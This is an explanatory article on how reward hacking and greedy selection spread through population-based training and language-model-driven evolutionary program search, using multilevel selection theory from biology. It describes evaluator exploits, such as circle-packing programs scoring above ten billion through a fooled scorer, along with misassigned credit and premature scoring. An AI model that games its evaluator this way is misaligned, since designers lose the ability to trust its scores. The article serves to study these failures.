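# Reward hacking by parts of a population in population-based and evolutionary training

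## How population-based training works and where a part can gain at the group's expense

Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks in parallel, and automatically and repeatedly replaces the worst of them with altered copies of the best. Evolutionary program search applies the same idea to computer programs. It keeps many versions of a program in a database, ranks them with a scoring routine, and uses the better ones as starting points for new versions. Each member of such a population is a variant.

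Both methods copy variants with high scores and discard variants with low scores, whether or not the score tracks what the designers wanted. Reward hacking usually means raising a reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. Most discussions treat it as something a single model learns, but in a population it can also spread by copying. What spreads may be a whole model, one member of a team, or just a setting that models inherit. This version of the problem has no settled name, and the relevant work is scattered across population-based training, program search with language models, multi-agent learning, and the biology of conflict between levels of selection.

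### One cycle of population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced population-based training at DeepMind in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. The method trains each model a little, measures it, has weak models copy strong ones, and alters the copied settings. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) includes a fairly standard version, run on simulated bodies that learn to run or hop. Its settings make a good worked example.

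Their population has 32 agents. Each agent has its own weights, the numbers in the network that learning adjusts, and its own hyperparameters, the settings that control learning but are not changed by it. This experiment varies two hyperparameters. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, and the entropy cost sets how strongly training favours varied actions.

1. At the start, the program draws each agent's hyperparameters at random, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001 and entropy costs between 0.001 and 0.1.
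2. All 32 agents train separately for one million steps of interaction with the simulator.
3. The program runs each agent for 512 episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and takes the average reward as the agent's fitness.
4. It ranks the agents and overwrites the bottom eight with clones of the top eight, weights and hyperparameters included. The 16 in the middle carry on unchanged.
5. It multiplies the clones' hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.25, chosen at random, and training resumes.

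A run of one billion steps repeats this cycle a thousand times. Suppose an agent and its descendants always rank highest, and each winner is copied exactly once per cycle. That lineage (the agent and all copies descended from it) then grows from 1 member to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and finally 32, filling the population after six cycles, or 0.6% of the run. Real takeovers should be slower because rankings shift, but a variant does not need to rank highest for long to take over.

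The factors 0.8 and 1.25 multiply to 1, so the alterations alone don't push a setting in either direction. If the learning rate falls steadily across the whole population, selection or chance drove it down. Jaderberg and colleagues instead used 0.8 and 1.2, which multiply to 0.96 and so add a slight downward drift of about 2% per copy. They also copied from the top 20% to the bottom 20%, with each model copying on its own schedule rather than under a central controller. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, reintroduced a controller for a speech-synthesis system and replaced the ranking with a tournament, in which a model is compared with one randomly drawn rival and the winner becomes the parent of the next model. These details change how quickly a lineage spreads, but the basic logic is the same.

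The score that decides which models are copied can differ from the quantity that training improves. Jaderberg and colleagues write Q̂ for the objective that the training steps improve and Q for the metric that the designers care about. In their translation experiment, 32 models trained by ordinary gradient descent while BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, decided which models to copy. PBT reached a BLEU score of 22.65 on the test set, compared with 22.30 for a heavily tuned baseline. They present selecting models by Q as a strength of PBT, and it is, since gradient descent usually cannot optimize BLEU directly. But Q is still a measurement, and in this experiment BLEU stands in for the good translations that designers want.

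The local signal is the score, reward or credit that determines whether a part is kept, strengthened or copied. The group objective is what the designers want from the system as a whole.

### The same loop with a language model writing the variants

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system whose core loop fits into six lines of code. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, break the same kind of loop into stages. They run it on a common benchmark, where the goal is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii.

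The loop first selects a parent program, which in their settings comes from the top fifth by score 70% of the time and from the remaining four fifths otherwise. It then builds a prompt from the parent's source code, the problem description and some instructions, and the language model responds with an edit to the code, which is the mutation. An evaluator, here a program that runs the edited code and adds up the radii, produces the score. The database stores the child program with its score, and a later cycle can draw it as a parent. A typical search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

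Evolving programs with a language model differs from PBT in two ways. First, a poor program usually stays in the database but has fewer chances of becoming a parent, so "losing" means leaving few descendants. Second, the mutations can make use of past scores. Multiplying a learning rate by 0.8, as in PBT, has nothing to do with how the evaluator works, but Novikov and colleagues put earlier programs and their scores into the prompt, so the model's edits can build on whatever raised the score before.

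Evaluation often takes the most computation, so many systems use a cascade, which starts with quick tests and runs the full test only on programs that do well on them. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a search for rules on what a language model can drop from its working memory, about 12% of the proposed programs got through the cascade in one large run, which cut computation roughly eightfold. But the quick tests also act as a selection step, because a program that does badly on them leaves no descendants, even if it would have done well on the full test.

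With a single population, parent selection tends to settle on an early high scorer, and the search then produces small variations of it. The usual remedy is the island model, which splits the population into groups that evolve separately and periodically exchange their best members. Ishibashi and colleagues use five islands in a ring and copy the top 10% of each island to its neighbours after every 50 programs. A child normally stays on its parent's island, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes for the open-source system OpenEvolve, so lineages evolve separately between migrations. Migration is optional in *AgenticEvolve* (2026), where the language-model agent working on an island sees the neighbours' best programs in a summary and decides whether to use them.

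Many of these systems add a grid, following a method called MAP-Elites. *RankEvolve* (2026) sorts programs into cells by code length and by how much they differ from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores strictly higher than the occupant, so a short, unusual program can survive alongside a long one with a much better score. Islands and grids slow takeover, but neither tests whether a score is genuine. Because programs are selected for migration by score, one with a falsely high score is among the first to move to the next island.

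### Where the methods are in use

Program search is now used in practical engineering. Novikov and colleagues report that by May 2025 Google had applied AlphaEvolve to job scheduling in its data centres, to a circuit in its AI chips and to the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a version for customers who have working code, a hard optimisation problem and a metric to improve. The research systems of 2026 target similar problems. *RankEvolve* evolves retrieval algorithms, which search engines use to find documents, and *CUCo* (2026) evolves code that combines computation with communication.

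*CUCo* uses a narrow local signal. A candidate program that passes all the checks scores 10,000 / (1 + t), where t is its running time in milliseconds, and one that fails the earlier checks scores zero. Among programs that pass, the score depends only on speed, so any other property that the checks leave out can get worse without lowering it.

PBT has been used longest in games and simulated control, including to train agents for Quake III Capture the Flag and StarCraft II. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) applies a newer variant to image classification and reinforcement learning. There is less evidence for language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) note that PBT has rarely been used in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. They trained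 eight copies of a small model on logic puzzles with automatically checkable answers. When they started from deliberately poor hyperparameters, average test accuracy late in training was 76.4% with PBT and 40.9% for eight independent runs. When they started from well-tuned ones, the figures were 77.6% and 75.4%. These results make PBT appealing, especially to a team that does not know the right settings in advance. It is much less clear how far findings about failures in simulated robots apply to post-training language models.

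### What can spread, and what it can damage

"Part" here means anything inside a larger whole that selection or reward acts on separately. In the simplest case, the part is a whole variant, such as one of the 32 agents or one program on an island, and its local signal is its score at evaluation. The group objective is normally the quality of one end product, either the final model or the best program. The algorithm of Jaderberg and colleagues returns only the member with the highest measured performance, so a fall in the population's average matters to the designers only if it makes the end product worse.

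A member of a team is also a part. In Capture the Flag, several agents play on one side, and Xu and colleagues point to recent work that trains several language models together to cooperate. The team produces one result, and a rule has to turn it into a reward for each member. That reward is the member's local signal, and the group objective is the team's performance.

Settings and rules also spread, even though they have no score of their own. A learning rate passes from a winner to its clone along with the weights, and it becomes more common whenever those weights score well. In AlphaEvolve, instructions for the language model can evolve in a separate database alongside the programs. The group objective here is the long-run progress of the search, so a good learning rate is one whose descendants are still improving many cycles later.

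In Xu and colleagues' system, a clear example of such a setting is the temperature, or degree of randomness, with which a model answers the validation questions. The system can change this temperature without affecting the model's training rollouts. A better temperature can therefore raise a model's fitness and get it copied even though its weights are no better. This is harmless if people later run the model at that temperature, and the researchers did use each model's current temperature on their test questions. It would be a problem if the final product ran at a different one.

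### Two tests for the failure

A part gains at the group's expense when it meets two tests.

- The copying test: the part multiplies, or gets strengthened, because of its local signal.
- The removal test: the group objective ends lower than it would have without that part. If G is the final result and G₋ᵢ is the result of the same run with part i taken out and its place open to the other parts, then G < G₋ᵢ.

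This adapts the ordinary definition of reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish a proxy reward r̃, which training optimises, from the true objective r*, which nobody can observe directly. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score higher on r̃ and worse on r*. They also cite a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. In a population, the shift can happen without any model changing its behaviour, when one variant comes upon an exploit, perhaps by accident, and the copying procedure spreads it.

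Neither test requires intention. A learning rate has no aims, but it can take over a population and leave the final model worse off.

The removal test is demanding because it compares the run with another that nobody carried out. It also excludes many cases. Suppose that a program with a fake score fills one island while another island finds a good solution that the designers recognise and keep. The fake program multiplied because of its score, but if the search would have ended with the same solution without it, it did no damage in this sense beyond wasted computation. In practice, researchers often settle for a rougher comparison, such as a population of the same size that trains without any copying, as Doulazmi and colleagues do. This can show that selection as a whole did harm, but it cannot identify the part responsible.

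Luck can look similar. An agent may find a good strategy early by chance, and copying it then helps everyone; Jaderberg and colleagues count this among the reasons why PBT works. Such a strategy passes the copying test and fails the removal test. An agent may also score well by chance in a single evaluation. Jaderberg and colleagues judged their game agents on only the last ten episodes, so this must have happened fairly often. A noisy score can cause the population to lose a better agent, but the clone does not inherit the luck, and the advantage tends to vanish at the next evaluation. An exploit does pass to the clone and raises the score again. Xu and colleagues guard against noise by replacing a model only when it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a set margin.

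Ordinary overfitting is closer to reward hacking. If the same few hundred examples are used to choose which models to copy in every round, the population adapts to the quirks of those examples. Xu and colleagues used 229 validation puzzles to choose which models to copy and kept 998 others for reporting, and the gains carried over. Overfitting usually means that true quality improves more slowly than the score, and fresh examples of the same kind reveal the difference. A reward hack can keep its high score on fresh examples, because it exploits how or when the score is computed, or who receives the credit for it. The boundary is not sharp, because an overfitted variant that crowds out a better one meets both tests. It seems right to count that case as a failure, whatever one calls it.

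### Three gaps between the local signal and the group objective

A part can only gain in this way if its local signal and the group objective come apart somewhere.

- The score can come too early, so that an agent which improves quickly and then stalls replaces one that would have ended up better.
- The evaluator can be open to fooling, as in the circle-packing search, where some programs scored above ten billion although the best valid packings score about 2.636.
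- The credit for a joint result can go to the wrong part, so that a team member grows stronger on wins that its teammates produced.

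## When selection between variants lowers the result of the group

The three gaps above all involve misleading scores. Selection can also lower a group's result when every score is accurate, if one member's score depends on what the others do. A member can then score higher by using what others provide than by providing anything itself. Biologists have studied this situation for decades, and much of their work is based on an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s.

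### Two groups of ten

In a simple example, two groups have ten variants each. Some variants are contributors, which help every member of their group. Group A has eight contributors and group B has two. A non-contributor leaves 1 + 2q copies of itself, where q is the share of contributors in its group. Contributing reduces a variant's own number of copies by 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
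|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies per contributor | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| Copies per non-contributor | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| All copies | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Contributors among the copies | 16.8 (76.4%) | 1.8 (13.8%) | 18.6 (53.1%) |

The share of contributors falls within both groups, but their overall share rises from 50% to 53.1% because the group with more contributors produces far more copies.

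If the same 20 variants are put into one pool, the share of contributors, q, is 50% for everyone, so a contributor leaves 1.5 copies and a non-contributor leaves 2. The pool produces 35 copies, as the two separate groups did, but only 15 of them (42.9%) are contributors. Members leave 1 + 1.5q copies on average, so in the next round the pool yields 1.64 copies per member, against 1.80 for the two separate groups. If the designers want growth, a non-contributor meets both tests for the failure, because it multiplies faster than its neighbours and the group would grow faster with a contributor in its place.

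### The Price equation at two levels

The Price equation splits the overall change into a part that comes from differences between groups and a part that comes from selection inside them:

W̄ Δq̄ = Cov(Wⱼ, qⱼ) + E(Wⱼ Δqⱼ)

- j labels a group.
- qⱼ is the share of contributors in group j at the start of the round, and Δqⱼ is the change in that share by the end.
- q̄ is the share of contributors in the whole population, and Δq̄ is its change.
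- Wⱼ is the average number of copies per member of group j, and W̄ is the average for the whole population.
- Cov is the covariance, the average over groups of (Wⱼ − W̄)(qⱼ − q̄). It is positive when groups with more contributors leave more copies.
- E is the average over groups. Larger groups weigh more in both averages, but here the groups are equal in size.

Each group's weight in the next round is proportional to its number of copies, so the new overall share is E(Wⱼ(qⱼ + Δqⱼ)) / W̄. Subtracting the old share q̄ and multiplying by W̄ gives E(Wⱼqⱼ) − W̄q̄, which is the covariance of Wⱼ and qⱼ, plus E(WⱼΔqⱼ).

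In the example, members of group A leave 2.2 copies on average and members of group B leave 1.3, so mean fitness is 1.75. The groups are 0.45 above and below that mean, and their shares of contributors are 0.3 above and below 0.5. The between-group term is 0.45 × 0.3 = +0.135. The within-group term is the average of 2.2 × (−0.0364) and 1.3 × (−0.0615), which is −0.08. Dividing their sum, 0.055, by 1.75 gives a rise of 3.1 percentage points. In the single pool, the between-group term is zero and the within-group term is −0.125, and dividing by 1.75 gives the fall of 7.1 points.

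Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the equation is an exact identity, true of any two populations linked by descent. Nowak and Highfield criticized it as "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" and warned that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank had used the word "tautology" himself, but he meant that rewriting a quantity can reveal something about it, as splitting a variance into components does. The critics have a point about prediction, because the equation takes Wⱼ and Δqⱼ as given, and predicting the result two rounds later requires a model that supplies them again.

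A positive covariance also doesn't show that the trait caused the success. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, describes a slightly harmful gene that happens to be common among individuals in good condition for other reasons. The gene becomes more frequent because those individuals reproduce more. A poor learning rate attached to good weights would spread through a PBT population in the same way. In the example, by contrast, the contributors do make group A grow faster. For that reason, Gardner objects to comparing such cases with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every subgroup reverses in the total because of a third factor.

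Gardner also shows that selection reliably raises the average fitness of groups only if there is no selection within them. Otherwise, selection can favour traits that make groups less fit.

### Why the rise does not last

Suppose the two groups keep growing by the same rule and never mix. The overall share of contributors rises from 50% to 53.1%, then 56.4%, and peaks at 57.8% after three rounds. It falls to 53.0% after five rounds and 47.6% after six, below where it started. By then group A makes up about 97% of the population, and the share of contributors within it has dropped from 80% to 49%. The between-group term shrinks as group A takes over, because almost no difference between groups remains, while the within-group term is negative in every round, so contributors eventually disappear.

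Contributors last only if something keeps re-creating differences between groups. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) expresses the balance between selection among groups and selection within them using r, the fraction of the total variance that lies among groups. In the example, 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25 lies among groups, so r = 0.36. Between-group selection has a strength of 1.5, because a group gains 1.5 copies per member for each unit of q. Within-group selection has a strength of 0.5. Contributors gain when 1.5r is larger than 0.5(1 − r), which means r above 0.25.

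Randomly reassigning everyone to new groups of ten does not achieve this. Random groups of size n have an r of about 1/n, so r is about 0.1 in groups of ten, and contributors become less common. With these payoffs, random groups would have to be smaller than four. How groups are formed therefore matters a great deal, and *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) points out that the Price equation does not describe it.

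*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* shows the same effect in an extreme case, where cooperators destroy themselves. When each group started with a similar mix, the total in the Price equation was negative and the cooperators could not persist. The covariance became strongly positive when groups started so small that most held a single type. The break-even point was a mean starting size of about 1.5 individuals per group, which agreed with the study's experiments.

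### Stronger selection can lower average fitness

*The Organization and Control of an Evolving Interdependent Population* (Vural, Isakov and Mahadevan, 2015) simulates a population whose copying rule closely resembles the one in PBT. Each of 200 agents either helps or does not help each of the others. Help raises the receiver's fitness by 1.01 times as much as it lowers the giver's, so more help means slightly higher average fitness. In every generation, the r fittest agents overwrite the r least fit. A clone helps the same agents as its parent and receives help from the same agents, and about 20 of the 40,000 possible helping links change at random.

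Without selection, random changes fill half of the possible links. As the researchers raised r from 2 to 9, help fell. Near r = 10, agents that took without giving could wipe out their providers in one step, and help could then return only through new mutations. Vural and colleagues note that the more strongly selected population was less fit. At still higher r, however, the agents organised into blocks that mostly helped other blocks, and average fitness rose above its level under weak selection.

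In this model, stronger selection can make the group's result better or worse, depending on how r compares with the mutation rate. This doesn't apply to PBT agents that train separately on their own copies of a task, because one agent's behaviour doesn't affect another's score. It becomes relevant when variants play with each other or share what they find.

### How much a contributor has to give

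Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, worked out when selection favours contributors in a population whose groups grow and split. There are m groups of at most n individuals. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the offspring joins its parent's group. When a group reaches size n it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and a random group dies to make room. A cooperator pays a cost c and provides a benefit b, which the other members of its group share. With no migration between groups, selection favours cooperators if

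b/c > 1 + n/m

With 4 groups of 8, the right-hand side is 1 + 8/4 = 3, so the benefit must be more than three times the cost.

"Favours" here means only that, when the condition holds, a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over the population than a single new variant with no advantage or disadvantage would be. In a population of 32, that neutral variant would take over with probability 1/32, so a favoured cooperator could still fail most of the time.

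The formula is also an approximation for many large groups, and here there are only four. *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) gives the more exact version, which without migration is b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). For 4 groups of 8, b/c must then exceed 5 rather than 3. The two thresholds are closer together if the same 32 individuals form more, smaller groups.

| Division of 32 individuals | Simple condition: b/c above | More exact condition: b/c above |
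|---|---|---|
| 4 groups of 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 groups of 4 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 16 groups of 2 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

Both versions assume weak selection, where payoffs change the chances of reproduction only slightly. They also assume that groups split so rarely that each becomes all cooperators or all defectors first, and that every group competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds this last assumption throughout the existing models of group selection. Migration makes it harder for cooperators to succeed. In the simple version, it raises the requirement by the migration rate divided by the probability that a full group splits. If these are equal, the requirement for 4 groups of 8 rises from 3 to 4.

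PBT badly violates the assumption of weak selection, because it overwrites the bottom quarter of the population with the top quarter. Program search on a ring of islands has regular migration, and only between neighbours. Neither 3 nor 5 should therefore be treated as a threshold for either method. The more useful lesson is probably that many small groups protect contributors better than a few large ones.

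### Why strong competition between groups can still fall short

*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) shows that even strong competition between groups may not produce the best possible groups when the best group is a mixture of variants.

In their model, members of a group interact in pairs. A cooperator gets b − c + d from another cooperator and −c from a defector. A defector gets b from a cooperator and nothing from another defector. The number d measures what two cooperators gain or lose by both cooperating, and it is negative if their efforts partly duplicate each other. A group in which a fraction x of the members cooperate has an average payoff of

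G(x) = (b − c)x + dx²

When d is between c − b and c, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group, but a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors. When d < −(b − c)/2, a mixed group does best, and the optimal share of cooperators is x* = (b − c)/(2|d|).

The model has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. If f(t, x) is the density of groups with a share x of cooperators at time t, then

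∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(π_C(x) − π_D(x)) f] + λ f [G(x) − Ḡ]

Here π_C(x) and π_D(x) are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in such a group, and Ḡ is the average payoff over the whole population. The first term moves every group towards defection. The second makes groups that do better than average more common, and λ sets the strength of this competition between groups relative to selection inside them.

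If λ is too small, cooperators die out. Above a threshold, the long-run average payoff is

G(1) − (θ/λ)(π_D(1) − π_C(1))

where θ is larger when the population starts with fewer groups close to full cooperation, and equals 1 when all mixtures are equally common. As λ grows the average payoff approaches G(1), the payoff of a group made up only of cooperators, but it can never exceed it. If a mixed group could do better than that, the population never gets there. Cooney and colleagues call this the "shadow of lower-level selection".

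With b = 3, c = 1, d = −1.6 and θ = 1, the best group has 62.5% cooperators and a payoff of 0.625, while a group of only cooperators has a payoff of 0.4. Cooperators survive only if λ is above 6.5. The average payoff is 0.2 at λ = 13 and 0.36 at λ = 65, and it reaches 0.4 with unlimited competition between groups. The population then has only 25% cooperators, because a group with that share also has a payoff of 0.4. For this game the limiting share is always 2x* − 1, where x* is the best share, so the shortfall from full cooperation is twice as large as in the best group. This fits an earlier result. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) found that cooperation cannot survive at all when groups do best with an even mix.

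Selection within a group keeps favoring defectors, so a group with the best mix soon has too many of them. Any group that has this mix much later must descend from one that started very close to full cooperation and stayed there for most of its history. During that time, the lineage multiplied at the rate of all-cooperator groups, so that rate limits the growth of the whole population.

*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) proves the limit for a broad class of models in which a group's success depends only on its own composition. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) studies the harder case in which groups compete in pairs and a group's success also depends on its opponent. The limit does not hold for all group selection, however. *Beneficial laggards* simulates groups that benefit once enough members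 contribute, and finds that selection at both levels can settle on a stable mix of contributors and free riders that serves the group well.

A free rider is not always harmful. In a group with more cooperators than the best mix, replacing a defector with a cooperator lowers the group's payoff, so the defector does not meet the removal test even as it spreads. Defectors become harmful once their share exceeds that of the best mix. Cooney and colleagues' result suggests that breeding whole teams, rather than individual members, may not be enough to prevent this harm if members also compete inside each team.

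### Meiotic drive

Genes are a well-documented example of a part that can spread while harming its carrier. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring, on average. In meiotic drive, one copy reaches more than half. Trivers's *Genetic conflict within the individual* describes the t-haplotype, a form of chromosome 17 that does this in male mice. A male with one t and one normal chromosome passes the t to about 90% of his offspring. The t produces a poison that damages sperm carrying the normal chromosome, and it also carries the antidote. Some of the damaged sperm swim in spirals, and others prematurely release the enzymes they need to enter the egg.

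A mouse that inherits the t haplotype from both parents usually dies, and males that survive are sterile. In the Price equation, the mouse is the group and its two copies of the chromosome are the parts. The within-group term strongly favours the t haplotype, while the between-group term works against it.

A simplified calculation shows how much damage this allows. Suppose that mating is random, every embryo with two copies of the t dies, and the t does no other harm. If male carriers pass it to 90% of their offspring and female carriers to half, the t spreads until two thirds of adults carry it and one embryo in five dies. If male carriers also passed it to only half, it would disappear. Trivers calls the t uncommon, so presumably it does more harm than this calculation assumes, or something else keeps it rare. For example, genomes can evolve ways to suppress drive.

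The t also brings other harmful genes with it. Trivers imagines a gene that raises male survival by 10% and lowers female survival by 15%. Selection would normally remove it. If it sits inside the t, drive makes the male benefit count 1.8 times as much, as if it were 18%, which outweighs the 15% loss in female survival. Over about three million years, the t has grown to around 1% of the mouse genome.

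Gardner excludes most cancers from selection in the strict sense, because the cells die with the body and leave no descendants in later generations. Designers of a training run can't ignore the equivalent case, because a lineage that ends with the run can still ruin the model that the run produces.

### Rival theories or two ways of bookkeeping

Biologists have argued for decades over whether selection between groups is a distinct process. The main alternative is kin selection, which explains helping by the likelihood that the receiver carries the same gene as the helper. Under its central formula, Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when Rb > c, where R is the relatedness between helper and receiver, b is the receiver's gain in reproduction, and c is the helper's loss.

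Traulsen and Nowak argued that kin selection might not explain their model, and they challenged others to derive their condition from kin selection theory. Lehmann and colleagues did, and obtained the same inequality. By the time a group splits, all its members descend from one individual, so relatedness within groups is 1 during competition between groups. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that group selection and kin selection are two concepts for the same process.

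*Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* writes the between-group part of selection as (b − c)R and the within-group part as −c(1 − R), where R is the fraction of variance among groups. These sum to Rb − c, which is Hamilton's rule. In the worked example, a contributor adds b = 2 copies to its group as a whole, itself included, at a cost of c = 0.5, and R = 0.36.

- Counting by groups: 1.5 × 0.36 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.22.
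- Counting by relatedness: 0.36 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.22.

Multiplying by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.055 either way, the same sum as before.

On this evidence, *Price's equation made clear* calls the long debate "largely over nothing". That seems right about which variants spread, at least in models where people have done both calculations, but other disagreements may remain. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* accepts that the two accounts are mathematically equivalent but holds that they offer different causal explanations. Gardner also regards the methods as equivalent, yet describes cases where only one is easy to apply. For example, a parasitic wasp may lay one male and one female egg in a caterpillar. The siblings compete for food, so kin selection clearly applies, but males and females contribute to later generations in such different ways that the pair may have no meaningful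 fitness as a group.

For population-based training, the choice between analyzing selection by group and by relatedness is mostly one of convenience, and neither method changes which variants get copied. Groups are easy to count when a program defines them, as it does with islands or teams. Relatedness is more natural when copies of one lineage are scattered through a population without clear boundaries.

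## Variants that score well early and hold back later training

Even when PBT agents train separately and every score is accurate, copying can make the final model worse. The program compares agents long before training ends, and the agent that is ahead then may have little room left to improve. Jaderberg and colleagues described PBT as "inherently greedy" when they introduced it, and later work found that the problem especially affects the learning rate.

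### How a low learning rate takes over

A high learning rate helps a network leave a mediocre solution, but it also makes the weights keep overshooting when they are near a good one. Lowering the rate lets them settle, and the score usually rises at once. People who set the rate by hand therefore keep it high for much of training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) uses a hand-tuned schedule of this kind for ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. The rate stays at its peak until the 30th pass through the data, then drops tenfold, and drops again at the 60th and 80th passes.

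PBT tends to lower the rate much sooner. Doulazmi and colleagues call the result hyperparameter collapse. In their setup it would go as follows.

1. Several agents are near the same mediocre solution. One of them is a clone whose learning rate the program has multiplied by 0.8.
2. Over the next million steps this clone settles into the solution and ranks near the top. Agents with higher rates are still moving around and rank lower.
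3. The program overwrites the lowest-ranked agents with clones of the highest-ranked. Some of these get a rate another 20% lower, and they do best in the next round.
4. As rates fall, agents explore less and are less likely to find a better solution before the next comparison. A clone whose rate goes up loses score straight away, and the program overwrites it before the extra exploration can pay off.

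The entropy cost can collapse in the same way, because an agent that varies its actions less earns more reward from the best behaviour it already knows.

The learning rate can fall quickly. Eleven successive copies that each multiply it by 0.8 reduce it more than tenfold, which could take as little as 11 million steps of a billion-step run. In Dalibard and Jaderberg's ImageNet experiments, a copy could halve the rate every 2,400 updates, so a tenfold drop could come after about eight passes through the data instead of 30.

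To measure the effect of such a schedule, they also trained a new network from scratch after each experiment, using the sequence of learning rates that had led to the best network. Average test accuracy was 71.7% with PBT's schedules, against 76.6% with the hand-tuned one. The new networks trained alone, without any copying, so the schedule itself accounts for the gap of about five points.

In one of Doulazmi and colleagues' PBT runs on Humanoid, where a simulated human-like body learns to run, the reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. The task has strong local optima, such as running on one leg, and an agent that abandons such a gait loses a lot of reward before it can find a better one.

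### Fifty million steps against a billion

Doulazmi and colleagues compared PBT with random search on five tasks from Brax, a physics simulator. Both methods used 32 agents and drew their starting learning rates and entropy costs from the same ranges. In random search, the agents kept those settings throughout and never copied each other. They ran each method with seven random seeds and recorded the best agent's score. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs. It also includes Multiple-Frequencies PBT (MF-PBT), the researchers' proposed fix.

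| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
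| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

At 50 million steps, population-based training (PBT) was ahead of random search on three tasks, although its lead on HalfCheetah was only eight points. At a billion steps, it was behind on four tasks and ahead on Hopper by less than 1%. The clearest case is Walker2D, where PBT gained 48 points between 50 million and a billion steps while random search more than doubled its score.

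These figures use the same kind of score that PBT selects on. If PBT had exploited a flaw in the evaluator, it should have scored higher than random search, so such exploitation is unlikely to explain the gap.

PB2 has the same problem, even though it replaces PBT's random alterations with a statistical model that predicts which settings will help. Doulazmi and colleagues also tested PB2, and it matched or beat PBT on most tasks but still fell behind random search in the long run. PB2 was built for smaller populations, so the test doesn't show it at its best. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the problem. Methods in this family are guaranteed to approach the return of the greedy schedule, and earlier work had wrongly claimed that they approach the return of the optimal one.

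Greedy selection is often good enough, however. In Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments, PBT beat random search in all three game domains, raising the score on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks from 93% to 106% of human performance. In their translation experiment, PBT found a learning-rate schedule that closely resembled the hand-tuned one. Chebykin and colleagues conclude that no current PBT variant is best both on tasks where short-term gains help later training and on tasks where they harm it.

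There is little evidence on whether this happens with language models. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, the learning rate rose early and fell later, and the lineage of the best model moved back and forth between very different settings. The population also kept using both available training losses to the end. This doesn't look like hyperparameter collapse, but a schedule that looks sensible can still lower the learning rate too soon.

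### Diversity collapse

Copying can also trap a population when no setting changes. Once one lineage has taken over, all the agents share its basic strategy. If a better strategy requires a different starting point, no remaining agent can find it. Doulazmi and colleagues call this diversity collapse.

To separate the effect of copying weights from hyperparameter collapse, one experiment kept every agent at the default settings and let PBT copy only weights. The comparison group was 32 agents trained independently at the same settings. On some tasks the copying population still fell behind, which falling learning rates can't explain. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D it did better, because copying spread the results of lucky exploration. PBT's performance on these two tasks dropped when it was also allowed to tune the settings, which suggests that hyperparameter collapse was the main problem there.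 This comparison is imperfect because the fixed settings were reasonable defaults, while the tuned runs began from random ones.

Using a larger population to preserve diversity helps on some tasks but not others. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer could get stuck in local optima and that 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains on their tasks. Doulazmi and colleagues found that going from 32 agents to 80 greatly improved PBT on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D, and that PBT did worse on Humanoid with 64 agents than with 32. They attribute this to a large population finding a strong local optimum sooner and then converging on it.

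Another variant saved the 16 best agents seen so far and put them back into the population every 50 rounds. This helped on Hopper, where PBT sometimes lost good behaviour it had already learned. On Humanoid, the saved agents soon all came from the same local optimum, so restoring them brought back nothing new.

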